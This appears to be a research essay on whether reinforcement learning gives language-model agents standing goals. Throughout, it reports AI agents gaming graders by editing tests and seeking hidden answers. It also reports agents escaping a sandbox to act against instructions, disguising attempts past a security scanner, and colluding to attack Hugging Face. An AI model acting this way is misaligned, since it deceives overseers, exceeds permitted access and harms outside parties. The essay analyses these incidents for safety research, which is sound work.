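A system is goal-directed to the degree that it steers toward an outcome despite obstacles and changing circumstances. People use the term in two ways. An agent with a *standing goal* works toward the same outcome in every context. An agent capable of *flexible goal pursuit* can work toward whatever outcome its context sets, and may have a different goal, or none, in the next context. For example, a coding assistant capable of flexible goal pursuit will install missing packages and work around a broken test runner to fix a crash, but will no longer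 pursue that goal when the next user asks for a birthday poem.

High capability requires flexible pursuit, because an agent can't complete a long research or engineering project without steering toward a result. It doesn't obviously require a standing goal. A standing goal is more worrying than flexible pursuit, because an agent that has one may keep working toward it when its users want something else.

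Long-horizon reward selects directly for flexible pursuit. Each episode's prompt sets a task, and the grader checks whether that task's outcome occurred. Training therefore raises

J = average over tasks g of P(outcome g occurs | the prompt asks for g)

An agent that pursued one particular outcome whatever the prompt asked for would fail nearly every other task. The exception is a fixed goal that helps on every task, such as getting the grading program to return 1. Suppose two agents can each fix 60% of bugs, and one task in twenty has a flawed grader that accepts a program with the bug still in it. The agent that does what the prompt asks scores 60% overall. The agent that tries to make the grader return 1 scores 60% on the tasks with accurate graders and 100% on the rest, or 62% on average. Training slightly favors the second agent. If every grader were accurate, training would favor neither,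 because both would behave identically.

Long episodes also select for holding a goal across many situations. In a 200-turn episode, an agent may read logs, write code and search documentation, and it gets no reward if it loses track of the task along the way.

Some people expect an agent's context-dependent goals to merge into a standing one. A person who drops everything whenever there is ice cream gets less done, and so has a reason to change. An agent on a project lasting months would have a similar reason to remove goals that conflict. However, GRPO scores each episode separately, so it gives no reward for resolving conflicts between goals from different episodes. The pressure to resolve such conflicts would be stronger if episodes were longer or the agent's memory carried over between them.

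### The reassuring argument

The case that agents will keep human-like motives has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model gets its capabilities and dispositions mostly from imitating human text.
2. Reinforcement learning changes the model only a little.
3. The trained agent's motives therefore stay close to human ones.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends both premises for current models in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), although he is very pessimistic about more advanced AI. When a language model writes one step of a skillful plan, he thinks 99% of the reason it writes that step rather than another is that people would write something like it in similar circumstances.

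Byrnes illustrates this with made-up probabilities that a model writes a difficult proof. The probability is 10⁻⁵⁰ for a model with random weights, 0.1% for a pretrained model, 1% for a model also trained on human or AI preferences, and 30% after RLVR. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining contributes about 156 bits of this improvement and the later stages about 8. (Pretraining's share is therefore 95% rather than 99%, but the numbers are only illustrative.) Byrnes concludes that post-training favors some pretrained behaviors over others instead of developing new ones, which extends the reweighting view to an agent's whole character.

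Some experiments support the idea that dispositions come from text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes work by Tice and colleagues (2026), who trained models on synthetic documents about misaligned AI and found more misaligned behavior afterward. Documents about well-behaved AI may have the opposite effect. But human-like motives can be bad. In *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes attributes the jealousy and spite of Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, to imitation of human text. Sydney, which had no reinforcement learning, tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife.

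The readability of models' reasoning is evidence for the second premise. A model that imitates people reasons in human language. RLVR usually scores only the result, so it doesn't reward readable reasoning, and enough training should push the reasoning toward whatever strings of tokens work best. The reasoning has become strange in places but is still mostly readable, so reinforcement learning can't have transformed these models completely.

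Evidence that reweighting changes few tokens is much weaker evidence about a model's goals than about the overall size of the change. A model may write "The test still fails, so I'll try another way" before an honest repair or before quietly changing the test. Its choice between the two can change while its vocabulary stays the same. In token-swapping experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, a small fraction of tokens accounted for the whole gain in accuracy, which also shows that a change in behavior can depend on very little of the text.

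In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes warns that the second premise may stop being true if RLVR grows enough, and that concern about deception should then grow with it. He also cites users' reports that recent reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. If the reports are right and reinforcement learning contributes as little as he thinks, the premise is less reassuring, because a small amount of this training was enough to cause the lying and cheating, and developers plan to do much more of it.

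### A goal may need few bits

The figures of 156 and 8 bits measure how much each stage raised the chance of a correct proof, but not what that information is about. Most of what a model learns in pretraining, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, has no bearing on what an agent tries to do. A goal may take very little information by comparison. If a pretrained model can already represent a million different aims and act on any of them, picking one takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. If that aim already governs 1% of the model's attempts, raising its share to 100% takes about 6.6 bits. A run of several thousand long episodes could supply either amount even at less than one bit per episode, which is roughly the rate Ord estimated for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

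A small change to the weights could still greatly change an agent's aims. Beren Millidge points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that slightly changing a large model's parameters can greatly change its behavior. But he also expects training to have little effect on tasks outside the narrow set that earns reward, so an aim that training selects on programming tasks might govern the agent only when it is programming. Such an aim could still do harm, but it would fall well short of a standing goal.

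One answer to the argument from few bits is that pretraining also supplies the aims that reinforcement learning selects among. A model trained on human text may continue "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat. Once the model has tools, a continuation like that can become an action with a human aim behind it. This seems right as an account of where an agent's first goals come from, but it does not settle which of them reinforcement learning will favor. Human text also includes the aims of swindlers, people who game exams, and fictional machines that want power.

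### How a rare disposition becomes common

Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behavior into three parts: friendly behavior that stays friendly, friendly behavior that turns into betrayal when an opportunity arises, and everything else, including grumpiness and incoherence. Training on human approval shrinks the third part but can't change the ratio between the first two, because raters can't tell them apart. He expects subsequent RLVR to enlarge the second part, because it selects for success by any means available.

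Suppose that on a set of hard programming tasks, 2% of an untrained agent's attempts come from a disposition to pass the grader by any means, and the other 98% are honest. The unscrupulous attempts pass 60% of the time and the honest ones 5%. Unscrupulous passes then make up 1.2% of all attempts (0.02 × 0.6) and honest passes 4.9% (0.98 × 0.05), so about 20% of the passing attempts are unscrupulous. Ideal reweighting on these tasks can't raise the disposition's share above that, because it multiplies every passing attempt at a task by the same factor.

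But the agent uses the same weights on its next tasks. If the disposition carries over completely to a second set of equally hard tasks, it starts at a 20% share, and its odds rise by another factor of 12 (60% / 5%). The table shows the disposition's share, in percent, for these tasks and for easier ones on which honest attempts pass 25% of the time.

| | Honest attempts pass 5% | Honest attempts pass 25% |
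|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 2 |
| After one set of tasks | 20 | 5 |
| After two | 75 | 11 |
| After three | 97 | 22 |

Complete carryover is a strong assumption, and training on narrow tasks may produce much less carryover. But in the example, a disposition that drove one attempt in fifty comes to drive nearly all of them, even though nothing in the example is new to the model.

The right-hand column resembles a proposal in *We need to RL less* to train on tasks that a model passes in about four tries on average. The essay argues that training at the edge of a model's competence causes misalignment like that of the "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In the example, easier tasks slow the shift toward cheating considerably but don't stop it, because cheating still passes more often than honest work. Fixing the graders, which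 the essay also recommends, addresses the cause. If cheating passed only 1% of the time, the same calculation would make it rarer with every set of tasks.

Developers who want more capable models also have a reason not to use easier tasks. The staged curricula for mathematics were meant to produce new successes by training on problems that a model barely solves or just fails to solve, and these are the problems developers would avoid under the proposal. Byrnes describes this tradeoff as an exchange rate, with developers accepting a worse ratio of treacherous to friendly behavior in return for competence. He expects better environments to improve the rate, but doesn't know whether they can eliminate the tradeoff.

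### Persistence helps with almost any goal

Training in an environment also rewards an agent for continuing after something goes wrong, and better recovery from errors was the clearest change in Zhu and colleagues' comparisons. Persistence isn't itself a goal, since it helps both an agent trying to fix the user's bug and one trying to fool the grader.

Some obstacles are deliberate. A "permission denied" message may mean that a setting is wrong, or that the owner of the files wants the agent to stay out. If the reward depends only on the outcome, an agent that stops to ask earns 0 and an agent that gets past the barrier earns 1. Training can therefore weaken an agent's restraint without giving it a new goal.

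Byrnes makes a broader claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). Random actions don't found companies or produce new sciences, so an AI needs some way to find the actions that do. In practice, he thinks it can find them only by imitating people with the relevant skills or through consequentialism, by which he means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfill them. He argues that an AI that goes far beyond human knowledge would have to rely on consequentialism, and he expects such a search to be ruthless by default. Even with an objective as harmless as making a person happy, the AI could end up drugging them by force.

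A commenter on the essay objected that reinforcement learning on top of human imitation might produce consequentialists with human-like goals. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To match humanity's progress, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate, so they would have to select ideas by their consequences. Over time, the influence of pretraining would fade until everything came from that selection. The commenter replied that humans made this progress with their social instincts intact, and asked why models couldn't learn the same process by imitation. Byrnes thinks language models can imitate what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not how the person changes during that month.

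This answers a question about open-ended learning over very long periods, but it doesn't establish how far an agent's motives move in a training run that starts from human text and ends after some weeks. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* is closer to that case. It predicts that the character of a model trained with huge amounts of RLVR won't resemble that of a person with the same quirks who learned in human ways, because the two kinds of training are so different. That is a reason to distrust conclusion 3 even when a trained model still sounds like a person, though the prediction doesn't include an estimate of how large the difference would be.

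Many of these worries are older than language models. Researchers who trained game-playing agents collected cases in which an agent satisfied its reward in an absurd way, such as a Tetris program that paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. On one view, language models have misbehaved less than people once predicted mainly because they learned from human text, and heavy reinforcement learning would bring those failures back. Byrnes calls this kind of failure "literal genie" misalignment and attributes it to training with automatic verifiers.

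Others expect duller behavior from a model that has learned only from verifiable rewards. Given a specification, it might write whatever was most likely to pass the usual tests, with no goals outside the task. The Tetris program supports both views to some extent, since it found a loophole that nobody intended but had no goals beyond Tetris.

### What new behavior decides about goals

An agent can learn to pursue a harmful goal using only actions it could already take. Even before training, the unscrupulous agent in the example could open a test file, change an expected value and report success. Someone could sample the untrained agent in each of those situations, find every action the trained agent takes, and correctly conclude that training had only reweighted its behavior, even though the trained agent cheats in 97% of its attempts.

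An agent can learn a new kind of step without acquiring a new goal. It might learn a debugging technique that its base model would never have tried, and use it for what it was already trying to do. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* proposes that training could preserve good values through "motive reinforcement". If a model regards its training as a means of becoming more helpful, and this shapes what it writes, reinforcing a successful attempt also strengthens the values that helped produce it.

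The same mechanism would strengthen bad motives that produce successful attempts. It also fails to protect good motives that don't contribute to success, just as it fails to protect a friendly opening sentence that appears equally often in attempts that pass and attempts that fail. In the programming example, honesty became less common because cheating passed more often, and it declined faster when the gap in pass rates was wider. The goal an agent learns depends on which motives lead to reward, whether or not its actions are new.

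Whether training produces new behavior affects how much researchers can find out before training. If a trained agent uses only steps that its base model already takes, researchers can sample the base model in situations the agent is likely to reach and see which dispositions appear and which would earn reward. The results will be incomplete if training produces new kinds of steps or if a disposition is too rare to appear in the sample.

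### Telling a learned goal from a learned habit

Suppose that after training, an agent edits the test files whenever its program fails a test. It may be aiming to pass the grader, or it may have learned a habit that a failed test triggers. Both would produce the same actions in ordinary training tasks, but an experimenter can distinguish them by blocking the edit or changing its effect. An agent that aims to pass should find another way when it can't edit the files, and stop editing them when that no longer helps, whereas an agent with the habit should keep trying to edit them whenever a test fails.

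| Change | Habit of editing tests | Goal of passing graders in programming | Standing goal of passing any grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test files are locked, but the grader has another flaw | Tries to edit them, then stops or repairs the program | Looks for another way to pass and uses the flaw | Looks for another way to pass and uses the flaw |
| The agent learns that no grader will run | Still edits the tests | Stops editing them | Stops editing them |
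| The task is a written report whose grader has a flaw | Writes the report | Writes the report | Uses the flaw |

The alternative flaw in the first test should be one that the agent never exploited in training, because otherwise exploiting it could be a second habit. Exploiting the flaw should also leave the bug unfixed, since an agent whose only goal is to help the user would look for other ways to repair the program too. The untrained agent has to take the same tests from the same frozen situations. If it also switches from one way of fooling the grader to another, the goal was there before the training under discussion, and that training at most made it more common.

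Tasks graded by both a program and another language model could provide another test. A commenter on *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* reads it as predicting that a model will infer which kind of grader it faces and cheat accordingly, exploiting loopholes in a program's checks and overselling its work to another language model. The commenter suggests looking at tasks that use both. If the agent's failures on these tasks are a mixture of the two kinds, it is probably switching between learned responses. If they cluster around work that satisfies both graders but misses the purpose of the task, training has probably selected for getting past graders more generally. The second result would be better evidence of a goal if the agent had never trained on tasks with two graders.

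An agent's own explanation of its behavior is weaker evidence than any of these tests, because the agent learned from human text how people explain themselves. The tests can also mislead. In Byrnes's account, lasting friendliness and friendliness before a betrayal look the same in training, and an agent with a hidden standing goal might recognize an experiment and behave well until it ended. Researchers could reduce this risk by running the same tests on checkpoints from the whole training run, starting with versions too weak to tell a test from a real task.

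## Evidence on goal-directed behavior in long-horizon agents

An agent that does badly on a task may lack the skill for it, or may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second failure as a lack of goal-directedness. They measure how much of its ability an agent uses on a goal that the prompt sets:

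GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

An agent scores 0 if it acts at random and 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it is bad at the task.

In one test, the agent has to pick two blocks from a set and stack them into the tallest tower it can. The blocks are 5 to 10 centimeters high and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so a careful agent measures every block several times. Everitt and colleagues first had each model estimate the height of single blocks, then used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as well during the full task. The score is the model's actual improvement over a random choice, divided by its improvement in the simulation. With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17.5 cm. If a model's simulated towers averaged 17.3 cm but its actual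 towers averaged 16.5 cm, it would score 1.5 / 2.3, or 0.65.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the spring of 2025. Most didn't fully use their abilities, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, then built its towers from single measurements. GPT-4o could assemble a given design almost perfectly when that was its whole job, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the design. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and that order mostly held when they were tested on whether they would rebuild a collapsed tower. This suggests a general trait, though every test took place in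 the same simulated world of blocks.

These results concern flexible pursuit of a goal in the prompt, not standing goals. Training may also have taught the models to keep their outputs short, which could explain the skipped measurements. The study didn't compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, although its formula would suit that comparison because GD would stay the same if training made an agent more capable without making it use more of its ability. The study also left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. Its findings may therefore not apply to the long-running agents of 2026, whose documented problem is closer to too much persistence than too little effort.

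*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of one agent. The agent's behavior held up when the researchers changed the environment without making the task harder, and when the task required an intermediate goal. But it was affected by irrelevant cues that looked like goals, which an agent firmly fixed on its goal should have ignored. Because behavior alone can't always show whether an agent lacks skill or isn't pursuing the goal, the researchers also used probes, which are small classifiers used to look for information about the goal in the model's internal activations.

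### Instrumental behavior at different stages of training

Some subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining access to more computers, help with almost any goal. If reinforcement learning makes a model pursue outcomes more strongly, it might also make the model favor these instrumental subgoals. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) examines this by comparing models with different types of training, but such models usually differ in other ways too.

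In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson avoided this problem by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through 16 checkpoints. They gave every checkpoint the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark with scenarios on topics such as shutdown, self-copying and deception. GPT-4o then judged whether each written answer contained instrumental reasoning.

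| Stage of training | Instrumental answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.0 |
| Preference training | 38.2 |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1 |
| RLVR, step 600 | 31.6 |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1 |
| RLVR, final | 11.8 |

Alparslan and colleagues compare the final model with the fine-tuned one. Instrumental reasoning disappeared on 13 tasks and appeared on 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But this comparison understates the decline during RLVR, which began after preference training had already raised the rate. The number of tasks with instrumental reasoning fell from 29 after preference training to 9 after RLVR.

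The peak at step 200 is much less certain. It is only six tasks above the level at the start of RLVR, and the verdicts of a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched GPT-4o's on just 55% of the answers at that step, when chance would have produced about 50%.

In this model, long training on checkable answers reduced instrumental reasoning. In preliminary results for a 32-billion-parameter version, it also fell, from 35.5% after fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end of training. However, the experiment cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so if later checkpoints reasoned at greater length, some of their answers may have ended before reaching a decision. The experiment also tested what the model wrote about a scenario rather than what an agent would do in one, and the reinforcement learning did not include long episodes with tools.

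Written answers of this kind depend heavily on the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) tested short additions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged instrumental behavior. An instruction-tuned model with 30 billion parameters gave instrumental outputs about 82% of the time with the first kind of addition and 3% with the second. The gap for the base model of the same size was only 35 percentage points, probably because base models follow instructions less reliably. A tendency that one line in a prompt can nearly eliminate is unlikely to be a standing goal. The difference between the two models more likely reflects flexible pursuit, or simply obedience, that post-training has strengthened.

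*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on realistic, low-stakes tasks in a command-line terminal and judged their actions by the state in which they left the environment. Task versions differed in whether the agent was monitored, how clear its instructions were, and whether it could get the result honestly. Instrumental behavior was rare across the 1,680 attempts. Two Gemini models accounted for 66% of the cases, and three tasks accounted for 85%. A general drive to gain power or avoid control should have appeared on more tasks. This pattern suggests that specific situations triggered the behavior in models already prone to it, but comparing ten different models can't show what reinforcement learning added to any one of them.

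### Cheating that models learn in coding environments

Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) that habits a model learned in coding environments spread to other behavior. This bears on whether the model has goals, because a habit triggered only by failed tests should not appear in other situations. Several experiments in 2026 examined parts of this process in other models.

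In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and several loopholes, so that cheating earned reward where an honest solution would fail. They trained a control model on a version without the loopholes. If bad conduct appears only in the first model, the likely cause is the rewarded cheating rather than reinforcement learning or programming practice in general. To try to keep the cheating from leading to broader misalignment, they also trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior, but this did not prevent it.

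*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares models before and after multi-turn agentic training, a comparison that most reports on larger models lack. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, and versions of it that had first learned to follow written rules or values, on coding tasks with exploitable graders. They then measured cheating on separate tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a program can pass only by cheating. The earlier training on rules or values did not prevent reward hacking. On another set of single-turn tasks, gpt-oss-20b already cheated often before the agentic training, so at least some of the disposition to cheat already existed.

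Such a disposition can start very small. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that some models learned on their own to exploit an imperfect reward during RLVR. Others learned to do so only if their earlier fine-tuning data contained a trace of cheating demonstrations. The earlier example of a disposition that began with 2% of attempts follows the same pattern. However, the tasks were short, and the paper makes no claim about agents that work over many turns.

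*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) follows the setup of the Anthropic study with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models learn about weaknesses in the testing environment in advance, either from the prompt or from documents in an earlier stage of training. During 500 steps of GRPO, a lenient grader determines the reward, while a strict grader checks the same programs without the model receiving its results. The gap between the two pass rates measures how much of the apparent progress is cheating. Because the models already know about the weaknesses, reinforcement learning only determines how often they exploit them.

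Developers run into the same problem when they train much larger agents. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's model of that name, coding agents often obtained the published fix for a bug instead of working one out. The fix passed the tests, so training could reinforce looking for it. The developers added training examples based on these cases and removed leaked solutions from the environments, then had a second agent search for remaining loopholes until it found none.

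A sensible programmer would also look up an existing fix in most jobs. An agent could do this out of a habit from pretraining, without aiming for a high score, and still defeat the purpose of the exercise. To show that it aims for the score, researchers would have to find it choosing a worse repair because the grader would score it higher.

The newer experiments support the finding that reward can amplify cheating, and *Shallow Beliefs* supports the finding that cheating can spread to other conduct. But these studies mostly involve models far smaller than the leading ones. Much of the public evidence on the leading models comes from evaluations and incident reports, which rarely have a control group.

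### Persistence past a restriction

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, it was told to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a submission to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then made the submission. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions, and when a security scanner blocked it, it disguised its next attempt.

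These cases have different explanations. Taking private solutions is consistent with trying to score well. The GitHub submission brought no obvious reward and looks more like the result of an agent completing every step mentioned in its materials, including one its user had ruled out.

Some of the misconduct may have been a malfunction in which the model forgot its instructions. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training this model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, since a sandbox that blocks an action is a reminder of the restriction. In the scanner case, the model wrote that it was working around the check. Experimenters could distinguish forgetting from prioritizing the result by repeating the restriction immediately before the agent acts. The reminder should stop an agent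 that had forgotten, but probably not one that prioritized the result.

OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring of whole trajectories, and later restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The post compares the model with earlier ones, which may differ in size, pretraining and much else, and gives no results for the same model before its long-horizon training. That training plausibly produced the persistence, especially since small agents also recovered from errors more often after training on many turns, but the post doesn't establish this.

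### A time horizon that depends on cheating

In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. The result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model exploited bugs in the evaluation or used methods that the task ruled out (METR, 2026).

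| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks with no data, so cheating must have been especially common on those tasks. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than it had seen in any other public model on the same agent software.

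In the examples METR gives, the model tried to uncover hidden tests or the expected answer. This behavior fits score-seeking much better than a malfunction, because a confused agent would have no reason to break rules exactly where doing so improves its result. The examples are weak evidence of a standing goal, because METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, and it focused its testing on capability, not alignment. Its post also doesn't compare the model with a version from before reinforcement learning.

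METR finds the openness of the misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. The same reasoning makes a future improvement harder to interpret. If the next model cheats less visibly, training may have made it more honest or better at avoiding detection. (OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

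### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular software vulnerability. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

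Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the automatic scorer. OpenAI's technical report on the incident puts more weight on a search for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons, sometimes several per agent, that 100 agents expressed when they joined at the busiest time.

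| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the system assigned each agent one main motive, it labeled about 60% as seeking the scorer and roughly 30% as seeking solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. The two motives also overlap, since a record of someone else's attempt might show how the scorer had handled it.

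The agents' behavior after they had worked out the expected answers is better evidence than these labels. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers, but the agents had read a paper about the benchmark and wrongly inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Instead of submitting, many spent days looking for ways to make their work appear legitimate. An agent with only a habit of submitting whatever answer it had found would have stopped much earlier. These agents changed their plans to fit their beliefs about what would pass, as one would expect of an agent that aims to pass a grader.

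However, a wish for a high individual score doesn't fully explain why some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances and so had little to lose, and some agreed only after others pressed them. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool for multi-agent work, and it believes the improvised communication grew out of that training. A habit of cooperating could explain the sacrifices even if the agents shared no long-term goal.

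Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, so confusion about permission doesn't explain it. A few limited what they did or refused to join. One agent that continued the attack reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. The agents often reasoned about deceiving the scorer and getting past automatic security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. That fits a goal limited to the evaluation better than a plan that extends beyond it.

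Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read the many long transcripts. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

The evaluation itself also contributed. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym have never been solved by any model. These are 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI's production software and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Because the aim depended so strongly on instructions and surroundings, it was not a standing goal, even if it was very persistent where it appeared.

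### Whether training through interaction was the cause

OpenAI's review of its training runs provides the most direct evidence. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned reward. In another, an agent had no tool for changing the time on a post, so it took control of the system, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run for the internal research model, probing of off-limits infrastructure also increased.

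Agents had also improvised a message board during training in May, and the research model trained while it was available. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to, rose sharply.

Interaction mattered in a way it couldn't have in single-answer training, because the openings existed only in the environment. Agents found them by acting, and rewards reinforced those actions. By the earlier argument from sampling, this is still consistent with training that reweights individual steps.

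The rate of a behavior can rise without the agent becoming more inclined toward it. Suppose an agent tries to cheat on 10% of its tasks throughout training, but the share of attempts that succeed grows from 5% to 50%. Successful cheating then rises from 0.5% to 5% of tasks. Counts of attempted probing are less affected by this problem, but an agent that works longer on each task also has more chances to probe.

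OpenAI's chapter on alignment gives no rate for the model before reinforcement learning and no results from a control run with repaired environments. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question. The Decoder reports that METR had called in an earlier post for independent investigators to examine such causes, including whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehavior. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

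A smaller experiment could separate inclination from ability. Researchers could take transcripts from the incident, stop each one just after the agent discovers the message board, and have checkpoints from throughout the training run choose the next action in an isolated copy of the environment. If the earliest checkpoint joined in as often as the last, training had mainly improved the agents' ability to reach the board. If only later checkpoints joined in, training had changed what the agents did once they found it. A second training run in environments without the loopholes, like the control in *Shallow Beliefs*, would then test whether the rewards for cheating caused that change.
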